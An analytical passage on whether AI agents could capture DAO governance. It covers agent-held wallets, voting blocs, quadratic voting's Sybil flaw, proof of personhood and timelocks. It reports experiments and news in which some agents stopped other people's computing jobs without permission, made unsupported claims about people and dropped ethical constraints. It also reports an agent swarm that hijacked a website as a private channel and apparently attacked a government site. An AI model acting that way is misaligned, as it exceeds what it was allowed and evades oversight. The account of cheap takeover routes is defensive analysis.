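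A language-model agent can misinterpret what its user wants or what a proposal would do, even if each account belongs to a different person. The clearest evidence of such agents in real votes is Event Horizon's pool, which had a little over 120 agents in the first weeks and more than 200 at its peak by Shreves's count. The pool cast 381 votes in September 2025, but the tally doesn't separate the agents that decided for themselves from those that followed a user's direct order. No one has yet publicly answered SEEDGov's question about who controlled the agents.

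## What changes when AI agents hold assets and act together?

The agents in Arbitrum's pool voted with tokens that the DAO had lent out and could take back. Agents with their own tokens would not depend on such a loan, and if enough of them voted together, they could outvote everyone else. The argument that agents could capture a DAO in this way has four premises:

1. Agents can hold and earn money, so they can pay for votes.
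2. Agents make attention cheap, so they can find weak DAOs that people overlook.
3. Many agents may vote as a bloc.
4. The bloc can use separate addresses, so other members may not notice it.

Some kinds of capture don't need all four. Assistants could capture governance by voting alike with their owners' tokens, without any money of their own, but an agent that pursues its own goals would probably need some.

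### Agents can hold and earn money

An agent can spend money from an account if its software can sign with the account's private key. How that key is kept determines whether a person can stop the agent or take the money back.

In the simplest setup, a developer opens an ordinary account, gives the agent the key and keeps a copy, so both can spend the money. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the same problem with agents on social media, where the developer can normally access everything the agent has and can post from its account without anyone noticing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how independent the agent is.

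Other setups divide control. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a two-key wallet on the TON blockchain. The owner puts money into this wallet, which is separate from their main one, and gives the agent an operator key. While the key is active, the agent controls everything in that wallet but nothing in the main one. The owner can revoke the key at any time, and TON advises owners to deposit only what they can risk. Algithami also describes splitting the power to sign among several parties, which makes the theft of a single key less dangerous.

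Only one setup is meant to give an agent sole control of its key. The agent creates the key inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed processor that a Dark DAO would use. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), not even the person who deployed the agent can then extract the key or sign in its place. The paper's example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Some have died out under market pressure. *AESP* (2026) aims to prevent this kind of independence and proposes wallets that would keep agents "economically capable but never economically sovereign".

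The best-known rich agent, Truth Terminal, was much less independent than its reputation suggests. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open-source language model and let it post on X. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. Traders then launched a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the agent's share was soon worth more than a million dollars, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

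Ayrey controlled the money throughout. He was managing the agent's wallet in October 2024, when the head of the exchange Coinbase offered to set one up for it (CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*). He also told CIP that he chose among the model's possible continuations. He credited the agent with creating a website for GOAT, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* found that it had not. People also donated a token called Fartcoin to the agent. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey later sold most of it privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". The wallets kept more than $7.4 million of it, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

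There is no well-documented case of an agent holding a large sum that no human could take back. Truth Terminal had millions, but Ayrey could move them. Spore.fun's agents come closer to independence, but it is unclear how much they held.

Market totals don't show how much agents control either. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), using data up to 1 September 2026, found 979 tokens from projects that combine blockchains and AI agents, with a total market value of $16.03 billion. People and companies presumably own most of these tokens. Of the 855 projects the researchers could classify, only ten described agents that take part in governance. Excluding one general-purpose blockchain, those projects' tokens were worth $50 million.

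Agents also earn very little from one another so far. Shen and colleagues studied x402, a standard that lets one program charge another for a service. Its main payment contract on the blockchain Base had handled 432,913 payments totaling $130,171. The median payment was $0.0012, so an agent would need almost 17 million of them to earn the $20,199 that bought control of Neutron. Most of the $130,171 moved on a single day, when accounts passed much of the same money from one to the next. These figures leave out other blockchains and payment routes, so the true total is higher.

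Allen and colleagues object that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy. The agent can pay without asking a person to approve each transaction, but its operator can still shut down the server or model it needs. Programs could also use conventional payment services long before agents had crypto wallets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents able to acquire, manage and spend resources would be a new class of AI system, but it also lists technical and security obstacles they would have to overcome to support themselves.

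The objection is right about today's agents, although shutting an agent down does not necessarily recover its money. If the key is sealed inside the hardware, the money may be lost to everyone. That would still be an improvement for a DAO, because nobody could vote with the agent's tokens without the key.

A human's power to take the money back also helps only if that person acts in time. Suppose an agent buys tokens and votes with them while its owner is on holiday. The owner can revoke its key on returning, but the vote may already have passed. At Neutron, 11 minutes passed between the attacker's purchase and the end of the vote. An agent doesn't need millions for such an attack, and the tokens left in Truth Terminal's wallets were worth more than 300 times what the Neutron attacker paid. An agent may not even need to own tokens, because it could rent votes or persuade holders to delegate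 to it.

### Agents make attention cheap

Small DAOs get some protection because finding a weak one takes an attacker a lot of tedious reading. An agent could do that reading for every DAO at once and repeat it every day.

Checking contracts for flaws already costs very little. Shen and colleagues describe GPTScan, a tool that breaks known types of flaw into smaller patterns, uses a language model to look for them in a contract, and confirms the matches with conventional code analysis. It took 14.39 seconds per 1,000 lines of code, cost about one cent per scan, and found nine flaws that human auditors had missed. More than 90 percent of its warnings about token contracts were correct.

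That last figure, known as precision, doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed, which matters because an attacker needs only one. EVMbench (2026), a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, separately tests how well agents find, repair and exploit serious flaws in contracts. The agents did better at exploiting flaws than at finding or repairing them. Both results concern flaws in code, but some takeovers, such as the one at Term Labs, didn't require any.

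Defenders can use the same agents too. A DAO could use them to check every proposal within minutes, at a trivial cost for any project with enough money to attract an attack. Moonwell's members, for example, might not have had to rely on blockful to notice the hostile proposal.

But a warning helps only if someone acts on it in time, and Beanstalk's developers did not. Abandoned projects may have nobody to warn and nobody who would pay even one cent for a scan, while an attacker has a direct financial reason to examine them. Commercial services offer to analyze proposals before a vote, but Shen and colleagues found no project that reported using agents to check whether a DAO had carried out its decisions correctly. Cheap scans therefore help defenders most in active DAOs with a delay before execution, and help attackers most in neglected DAOs with no delay.

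### Many agents may vote as a bloc

Agents could vote together because they agree to, because each expects the others to cooperate, or because they run on the same model and reason the same way. Researchers have studied all three, but none of the experiments described below involved votes in a DAO.

Early evidence of tacit coordination came from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. GPT-4 is long out of date, and firms have an obvious shared interest in high prices that token holders with different aims may not have.

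Agents that share a model can all make the same choice even when it hurts everyone. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on a GPT model choose between two roads. The agents received a routing tip and, in some runs, a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. With the warning, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road.

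Giving agents different information can reduce this uniformity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose where to send requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. All agents in a group saw the same record. Some groups received nothing else, some received one number shared by all nine agents, and in others each agent received a different number. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs without a number, 5.12 with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers.

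Almost the same share of agents chose option A with shared numbers (160 of 216) as with different ones (158 of 216), but with shared numbers, the members of a group tended to choose alike. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this, and it would not reveal whether agents tend to vote alike either. Suppose nine assistants each support two thirds of all proposals. If they decide independently, all nine will support a given proposal less than 3 percent of the time. If they always reach the same answer, all nine will support it two thirds of the time.

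Owners' preferences could serve the same purpose as the different numbers. The evidence from Arbitrum is mixed, because the agents there split on proposals but Event Horizon still considered them too alike.

When agents work for different people, they often coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where people had to share something scarce, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

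| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | urgent patients seen and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a special request. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as teams did. Team members often messaged each other too late, after one had already placed the order. They also overrode each other's changes, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs.

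As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission several times per run, but Claude Opus 5 agents never did.

This is fairly good evidence that thousands of personal agents would not spontaneously organize a takeover, but weaker evidence about whether they would vote alike. The agents sharing a budget had to coordinate different actions, whereas members of a voting bloc only need to vote the same way. The uniform behavior that caused a traffic jam in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues would therefore help them win.

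Coordination also improved when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget and told the lead to rank jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. Someone organizing a voting bloc could add a similar lead, or avoid the coordination problem by running all the accounts from one agent.

Even agents that share a goal may act less ethically in a team than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but dropped ethical constraints, partly because each agent considered only its own part of the work.

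*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes using five Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to choose between catching at least 95 percent of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers compared a single programmer with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran most versions about 30 times.

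With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

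Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. Those three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

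A DAO could run into the same problem if it had one agent summarize proposals, another check code and a third vote. Each might do its own task well while a harmful proposal passed. That would make it easier for someone else to capture the DAO, but it would not show that the agents wanted power. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only cooperative agents, all from one developer.

Agents have also worked together outside experiments in ways nobody intended. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a group of agents took over a developer website and used it as a message board while solving benchmark tasks. The nonprofit Transluce believes the same group later attacked an Australian government website when it could not find the answers it needed in public sources. These agents shared a task and were not trying to gain money or votes, but they set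 up their own communication channel when it was useful to them, so a DAO can't assume that separate agents will act independently.

### Separate addresses can hide a bloc

The number of accounts is a poor guide to how many parties are behind them. The ERC-8004 registries for agents opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September, Shen, Zhang and colleagues had counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. Most were on BNB Chain, where the average address had registered only 1.2 agents. The researchers think this fits the pattern of airdrop bots, though it could also mean that the agents have many owners.

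Blockchains are public, so analysts can sometimes link addresses by following the money. At Hifi Finance, a researcher traced the last-minute votes to four transfers. This works when one buyer funds many accounts, but not for assistants that run on the same model and have different owners, because no payment connects them. Only their votes might show that they act alike.

Voting-Bloc Entropy is a way to measure how concentrated power is once such accounts are grouped together. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) set out an early version, and Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, developed it further. The first step is to put voters in the same bloc if they gain and lose from the same outcomes across a set of votes. The second is to calculate how evenly tokens are spread across the blocs:

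VBE = *F*(blocs, tokens),

where *F* can be any measure of how even the distribution is. A simple choice is min-entropy, which depends only on the largest bloc. If *T* is the total number of tokens and *M* the number held by the largest bloc, then

VBE = −log₂(*M* / *T*).

A value of zero means that one bloc has all the tokens, and higher values mean that power is more widely spread. (The definition printed by Fábrega and colleagues lacks the minus sign, but their proof includes it.)

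Suppose a DAO has ten voters with ten tokens each. If they all have different interests, the largest bloc has 10 of the 100 tokens, and VBE is −log₂(0.1), or about 3.32. If six of them vote as one, the largest bloc has 60 tokens, and VBE falls to −log₂(0.6), or about 0.74. By this measure, the DAO is then as concentrated as one with 1/0.6, or about 1.67, equal blocs.

If each of the six spreads its tokens over ten addresses, there are 64 accounts instead of ten, and none has more than 10 percent of the tokens. A measure based on accounts would show no concentration, or even an improvement, but VBE stays at 0.74. Fábrega and colleagues prove that such splitting never changes VBE as long as all of a person's accounts have the same interests.

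Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so the researchers infer them from past votes, sorting voters into three groups over ten proposals at a time. They checked the method on Uniswap, which holds an off-chain poll before its binding vote. The poll is supposed to build agreement, so blocs should be larger in the binding vote. The measure fell from 0.78 to 0.66, as expected. These values aren't comparable with the 3.32 above, because sorting voters into three groups limits the measure to about 1.58.

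VBE could miss capture by AI agents because it treats holders who don't vote as one bloc, on the assumption that they all have little interest in the outcome. In the hypothetical DAO with 1,000 tokens, 900 of which usually aren't voted, VBE is about 0.15. If assistants built on one model began casting all 900 votes the same way, VBE would still be about 0.15 because the largest bloc would be the same size, but that bloc would now win every vote. Anyone using VBE to watch for capture would also have to track turnout.

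Past votes also can't reveal a bloc that has never voted together, such as one formed with tokens bought minutes before a deadline. And voters may agree because they are right, not because they are coordinating. Most DAO proposals pass by huge margins, and the researchers suggest giving less weight to those that nearly everyone supports. Fábrega and colleagues argue that secret ballots make voters more independent because they no longer have to follow influential members, but secrecy would also hide the individual votes needed to detect a bloc.

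### A human attacker with money needs no AI

The published accounts of the takeovers at Neutron, Term Labs and Build Finance don't attribute them to AI agents. If control of a DAO costs $20,199, anyone with that much money can buy it today. A DAO in Neutron's position would gain more from a timelock than from worrying about swarms of agents.

This objection is convincing when an agent is a human attacker's tool. AI may let the attacker examine more DAOs and work faster, but the attack still goes through the same vote, and the same safeguards work against it.

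Raising the price of control would not help if thousands of people used assistants that vote alike, because those people already own the tokens and nobody would have to buy any. There may also be no attacker to catch. The members could lose control of their DAO because each of them let an assistant vote to save time.

An agent with its own goals is an intermediate case. A voting contract handles it like any other account with tokens, so defenses against a rich person would also work against a rich agent. But a person may fear prosecution or accept a deal, as Humpy did at Compound. An agent whose key is sealed in hardware might do neither, and its operator might be unable to make it return the money.

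## Can voting be limited to humans?

When each token carries one vote, spreading tokens over many accounts can hide a bloc, but it doesn't add votes. However, an agent can buy as much voting power as a person with the same amount of money. A DAO could instead give each person one vote, or make each additional vote more expensive than the last. Either rule would limit a rich agent's influence, but only if the DAO knows how many people are behind its accounts, because one party can defeat both rules by using many accounts (a Sybil attack).

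Sybil attacks are common wherever extra accounts bring an advantage. Someone used one on Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum, which gave votes to members rather than tokens. The ERC-8004 registries let users leave feedback about AI agents, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged 96.3 percent of that feedback on BNB Chain as coming from Sybil accounts. On Base, another blockchain, the study flagged 713 of the 770 feedback records with purported proof of payment, or 92.6 percent, the same rate as for records with no evidence. These are estimates from a detection method, but they suggest that a claimed payment is weak evidence that a reviewer is genuine.

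### What quadratic voting is for

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes a version, as a reform of democracy, in which people pay with "voice credits". The aim is to let people express how much they care, which they cannot do with one vote each.

Suppose a proposal would bring two members a benefit of 10 points each and cost a third member 30. It passes by two votes to one, although the group loses 10 points overall. Now let the members buy votes. Let *u* be a member's gain from the proposal (negative for a loss), *v* the number of votes they buy, and *q* the effect of one more vote on the expected outcome. Another vote is worth *q* × *u* to the member. Its price rises at the rate 2*v*, the derivative of *v*², so the member keeps buying until

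*q* × *u* = 2*v*, which gives *v* = *q* × *u* / 2.

If *q* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, so the vote total has the same sign as the sum of their gains and losses. With *q* = 0.2, the first two members buy one vote each and the third buys three against, so the proposal fails. Only a quadratic price produces this proportionality, because only a quadratic price has a straight-line derivative.

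In reality *q* is not quite the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, nevertheless prove that the expected loss from bad decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. Their proof assumes that:

- the group chooses between two options;
- each voter knows their own gain or loss but not those of others;
- these values are independent draws, within fixed limits, from a distribution everyone knows;
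- near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually instead of jumping from one option to the other.

Even then, a single extreme opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to defeat a proposal that voters favor on average. The chance that such a person is among *N* voters is roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

The model also assumes that every voter is a separate person acting alone, which a DAO cannot take for granted. The wiki article *Quadratic Voting* lists other critics. The legal scholar Richard Hasen argues that collusion and unequal wealth would undermine quadratic voting in practice, and Goodman and Porter show formally that it leads to the best policy only under restrictive conditions.

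### One person with a hundred accounts

A person with 100 credits in one account can buy 10 votes. If the same person spreads the credits over 100 accounts, each account can buy one vote for one credit, for a total of 100 votes. In general, *C* credits in one account buy √*C* votes, but divided evenly among *k* accounts they buy

*k* × √(*C* / *k*) = √(*k* × *C*).

DAO designs often leave out the credits and give an account with *w* tokens √*w* votes, but this rule has the same flaw. Suppose the regular voters in the hypothetical DAO are 100 people with one token each. A newcomer with a single account would need more than 10,000 tokens to outvote them, ten times the total supply. By putting one token in each of 101 accounts, the newcomer could outvote them with 101 tokens, as many as under one token, one vote.

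The rule can even make a takeover cheaper. If the regular voters are ten honest members who each keep ten tokens in one account, they have about 31.6 votes between them. A newcomer can outvote them with 32 tokens split across 32 accounts, because under the rule tokens held together carry fewer votes than tokens held separately.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that no choice of curve can fix this. Let *f*(*w*) be the number of votes a rule gives to an account with *w* tokens. If an account with some amount *m* gets any votes at all, a person with *a* tokens can fill *a*/*m* accounts, rounded down, and cast at least

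⌊*a* / *m*⌋ × *f*(*m*)

votes. That number grows in proportion to *a*, so large holders keep their advantage. Network fees and minimum balances reduce the votes per token but don't change the proportion. A fee that rose with each additional account could work, but charging it would require knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

Bennett and colleagues also recalculated 50 past proposals from five large DAOs as if they had used quadratic voting. On average, matching all the votes cast would have cost an attacker less than a thousandth of what it would have cost under one token, one vote. The real gap could be smaller, because the calculation assumes that honest voters each keep their tokens in one account and that no new voters turn out to stop the attack.

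### A credential for being a person

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. Research on anonymous credentials goes back to the 1980s. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by 32 people from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organizations, argued that AI had made them urgent because it was becoming hard to tell from people online and cheap enough to use on a massive scale. Tests such as CAPTCHAs would no longer stop it, the paper argued, and institutions might respond by demanding everyone's legal identity.

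One proposal is a credential that would show only that its holder is a person. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, and the services and the issuer must be unable to link those pseudonyms, even by working together.

In a DAO vote, a person could enroll once with an issuer and store the credential on a phone. When the person votes, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym that is always the same for that DAO. The voting contract checks the proof and rejects a second vote under the same pseudonym. Neither the proof nor the pseudonym reveals who the voter is, and the phone produces a different pseudonym for each DAO.

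Adler and colleagues based the scheme on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. They did not favor any particular issuer and thought people should be able to choose among several. But if a DAO accepts three issuers that don't compare their lists, a person who enrolls with all of them gets three votes.

### Four ways to check that a person is new

Issuers can check that a voter is human by comparing biometrics, relying on government identification, asking other people to vouch for the voter, or collecting indirect evidence. World ID, formerly Worldcoin, scans a person's iris and compares the scan with earlier ones. BrightID examines connections between people who know each other. Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, combines many weaker signals. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) lists online accounts, blockchain activity, biometrics and vouching among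 these signals. The paper also describes SmartPhoneDemocracy, a proposed voting system that would use the European Union's digital identity wallet.

| Method | Check for uniqueness | Main weakness | Who may be unable to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric (World ID) | comparison with earlier scans | a dishonest scanner, or people who sell their credentials | people who can't or won't have a scan |
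| Government documents (EU wallet) | state records | false documents, or a state that invents or refuses identities | people without papers or from other countries |
| Social vouching (BrightID) | pattern of connections | fake accounts that vouch for each other | people with few contacts in the network |
| Scored credentials (Human Passport) | enough separate pieces of evidence | evidence that attackers collect or buy | people with little online history |

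Bennett and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between privacy, inclusion and resistance to attack. A stricter check is harder to fool, but it demands more personal information and turns more people away. In a DAO, those people may include token holders who could vote before. *TwoStepDemocracy* notes that proofs of personhood have not yet been used on a large scale, so there is little experience of how they hold up when millions of dollars depend on a vote.

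Buterin raised similar objections in a 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood, where he grouped the risks under privacy, accessibility, centralization and security. Centralization is the most serious of these for voting. Outsiders can't verify how a scanning device was built, so its maker could use a hidden flaw to create any number of fake identities. The zero-knowledge proofs would not reveal this, because each fake identity would have a valid credential.

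In 2025 Buterin added that a strict limit of one credential per person can harm privacy even when the proofs reveal nothing. People limited to one account at each service lose the protection of keeping separate ones, and a government or employer could force them to disclose everything they did under that account. He preferred a mix of issuers that would let people obtain a few identities but make large numbers expensive. Quadratic voting can tolerate people having a few identities. If votes grow with the square root of tokens, a holder who splits the same tokens among three identities gets about 1.7 times as many votes, compared with three times as many under one person, one vote.

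### A human enrolled, but did a human decide?

A valid proof of personhood shows that someone passed the issuer's check at some point and that whoever cast the vote had access to that person's credential. It doesn't show that the same person is still using the credential, has read the proposal or decided how to vote. Enrolled people can sell or lend their credentials, have them stolen, or connect them to an AI assistant and forget about it.

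An attacker could therefore rent real people's credentials instead of inventing fake people. Bennett and colleagues call proof of personhood a "necessary but not sufficient" defense for this reason. It protects a vote only if getting enough credentials costs more than the attacker stands to gain. Suppose the hypothetical DAO gives one vote to each verified person, 100 people vote against a proposal, and credentials rent for $20 each. An attacker could rent 101 credentials for $2,020 and gain control of $50,000 in assets.

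Small bribes are especially tempting if people can vote without owning tokens. Someone with no tokens or deposits in the project loses nothing from a bad decision, so by Buterin's reasoning on vote buying, any payment is worth taking.

Requiring both tokens and credentials is more robust because an attacker has to acquire both, although extra tokens can partly replace credentials. Under square-root voting, an attacker with *T* tokens and *k* rented credentials has √(*k* × *T*) votes. To outvote 100 people with one token each, an attacker with 400 tokens needs 26 credentials, while one with 101 tokens needs 100.

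Bennett and colleagues suggest an identity quorum, which would require a proposal to have both enough token-based support and a minimum number of verified people in favor. If the hypothetical DAO required 40 people, the newcomer with 101 tokens would have to persuade or pay 39 others. That would be hard for someone who buys tokens minutes before a deadline, as the attacker did at Neutron, but easier for an attacker with months to prepare. Honest proposals would also fail whenever fewer than 40 verified people voted.

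An AI agent could get around these rules in the same ways as a human attacker, such as by paying a person to have their iris scanned. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which would require every agent to have a human owner, acknowledges that this guarantee is only as strong as the personhood check. Without one, an agent could name another agent, or a new account of its own, as its heir. Agents on an open blockchain could also ignore the ownership rule.

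### Agents with a person's permission

Some designs from 2026 accept that agents will act for people and try to count the people behind them. In October, World launched tools for banks that combine checks for a live person, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). A month earlier, it released a free toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, meant for age checks and digital identity (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026).

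*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to a person, so that others can see when several agents have the same principal. Within a single DAO, this need not conflict with the privacy that Adler and colleagues wanted. If all of a person's agents have to use that person's pseudonym for the DAO, the contract can count them as one voter without revealing who that person is or whether their agents are active in other DAOs.

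*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) specifies how the permission could work. A smart-contract wallet carries out an agent's action only if the person owns the agent, the permission is current and the owner has not revoked it, among other conditions. Each action also waits for a set time after the agent submits it, so an attentive owner would have a chance to cancel it. The paper proves that nobody can impersonate a registered agent as long as its signatures are secure. It treats the mass creation of new, valid identities as a separate problem and relies on registration fees to discourage it. Bennett and colleagues' argument implies that such fees make each fake identity more expensive but do not limit the number.

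Xia and colleagues list identity for agents among their open problems because proofs of personhood don't carry over to programs that anyone can easily copy. Tying agents to people avoids having to define what counts as one agent. If the hypothetical DAO's newcomer runs 150 agents, they share one credential and have one vote. But if 150 silent holders each verify themselves and authorize an assistant built on the same model, the check correctly accepts all 150 votes, and the regular voters still face a bloc that can outvote them.

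A system can count people correctly and still not give them control, as in the community that *Bit-politeia* (2026) proposes. Each resident must authorize an AI agent and can take part only through it. The agent's first aim is to promote science and innovation worldwide, its second is the community's prosperity, and its third is the resident's rights and interests. Every agent would have exactly one human behind it, but would put that human's interests last when the aims conflicted. The paper also suggests common base models and public prompts to keep the agents' character consistent.

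A DAO could ask voters to prove their personhood again for every ballot, for instance with a new face scan. This would make it harder to rent out credentials in bulk or leave an agent to vote unattended. But voters could still scan their faces and approve whatever the agent recommends, and the extra effort would probably reduce turnout among the small holders whom one person, one vote is supposed to help.

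### The warning about BN254

All these systems assume that nobody can forge the proofs. Allen and colleagues say the chance of forgery is negligible under standard cryptographic assumptions. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that one such assumption may no longer hold. The assumption concerns BN254, an elliptic curve that many zero-knowledge proofs on Ethereum depend on. White quotes the researchers' advice that the curve "should now be treated as insecure" against ordinary attackers. According to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, the danger comes from today's computers rather than future quantum machines.

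The Foundation did not explain the weakness or say what an attack would cost. Justin Drake wrote separately that there was a "material chance" that someone could empty the privacy service Tornado Cash with one forged proof, at a cost far below the amount it held. Its contracts held about $491 million, and nobody can change them to use another curve. The Foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing. Two other privacy tools that use BN254, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million.

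Outsiders can't check the claim without the details. The Foundation has good reason to withhold them, because publishing them could help thieves. It also has good reason to avoid a false alarm, which would disrupt projects across its own network. A DAO that uses BN254 therefore has more to lose by ignoring the warning than by acting on it.

There is less agreement about how far the problem extends. The Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected. A day later, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* that Buterin had extended the concern to BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use. Buterin also said that work on a quantum-resistant replacement for the validators' cryptography had sped up, but gave no date. If BLS12-381 failed, the security of the blockchain and every vote recorded on it would be in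 question.

Ordinary token votes don't depend on BN254, because Ethereum accounts sign transactions using a different curve, secp256k1. Anonymous votes are more exposed, because MACI, a secret-ballot system that deters vote buyers, originally used proofs based on BN254. So did Semaphore, a protocol for proving group membership anonymously, which World ID adopted for its own proofs. White's report lists neither MACI nor World ID among the affected projects and includes no statement from their makers. A DAO that uses either system would need to check which curve its version uses.

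The effect of a forged proof depends on what the real proof was supposed to show. If it shows that a voter is enrolled, an attacker who can forge it doesn't need to rent credentials. Each forgery could use a new pseudonym, so the contract would count it as another person. Members might notice if 700 votes arrived from a group of 500, but 300 forged votes and 200 real ones would not exceed the number of people enrolled.

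In systems such as MACI, an operator counts secret ballots and publishes a proof that the count is correct. A dishonest operator who could forge that proof could publish a false result, and the contract would accept it. Voters could not recount, because only the operator can decrypt the ballots. The forged proof would not by itself reveal how anyone had voted.

The warning also weakens one of the two limits on AI that Adler and colleagues relied on. They wrote in 2024 that neither people nor AI systems had an efficient way to solve certain problems that cryptography relies on. The published accounts don't say that AI found the weakness in BN254, but Buterin has also demanded that AI companies make clear which cryptography is at risk, according to a headline in Observatorio Blockchain, which published Maldonado's report. Anyone who can use the flaw can create voters, whether a person or a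 model finds it.

A DAO that counts people with BN254 proofs may have to vote on replacing the curve using the same proofs it no longer trusts. An attacker who could forge enough voters to take the treasury could also vote down the replacement.

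## Can delays, vetoes and limits on power stop a hostile majority?

Proof of personhood is meant to keep one party from assembling a majority. Other safeguards are designed for cases where a hostile majority wins anyway, whether with bought tokens, rented credentials or forged proofs. They delay its decisions, let someone veto them, or let outvoted members leave with their money. Other designs restrict AI agents directly by capping their votes or limiting what their wallets can do.

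### A delay needs someone who can act

A timelock delays the execution of a proposal that has passed, giving members time to find out about it, but doesn't change the result of the vote. The delay helps only if somebody is watching and has a way to respond.

In August 2026, the monitoring systems of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance flagged a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, according to Binance's account as relayed in Faridi (2026), *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect, and Binance says it helped to neutralize the threat. An outside firm also raised the alarm at Moonwell. A small DAO can't count on such help, because no outsider has a duty to monitor its proposals.

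Token holders may notice a hostile vote and still have too little time to reverse it. Suppose the hypothetical DAO with 1,000 tokens holds seven-day votes and has a two-day timelock. After the newcomer wins by 101 to 100, two holders who didn't vote decide to oppose the proposal. With the regular voters they now have 102 votes, but a new vote would end at least five days after the newcomer could have emptied the treasury. They need a guardian who can cancel the proposal, or a right to withdraw their money within two days. A ten-day timelock would leave time for another vote, but it would also delay urgent repairs. In 2020, for example, MakerDAO's 72-hour delay slowed its defense against false prices.

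Lido, a service that stakes users' ETH (locks it up to help run Ethereum, in return for rewards), builds a delay into its voting. Voters can at first vote for or against a proposal, but every vote ends with an objection phase that accepts only votes against, according to Lido's *Governance Stack*. Someone who bought tokens minutes before the deadline, as the attacker at Neutron did, would have to vote in favor before the objection phase began, leaving opponents 48 hours to vote against the proposal.

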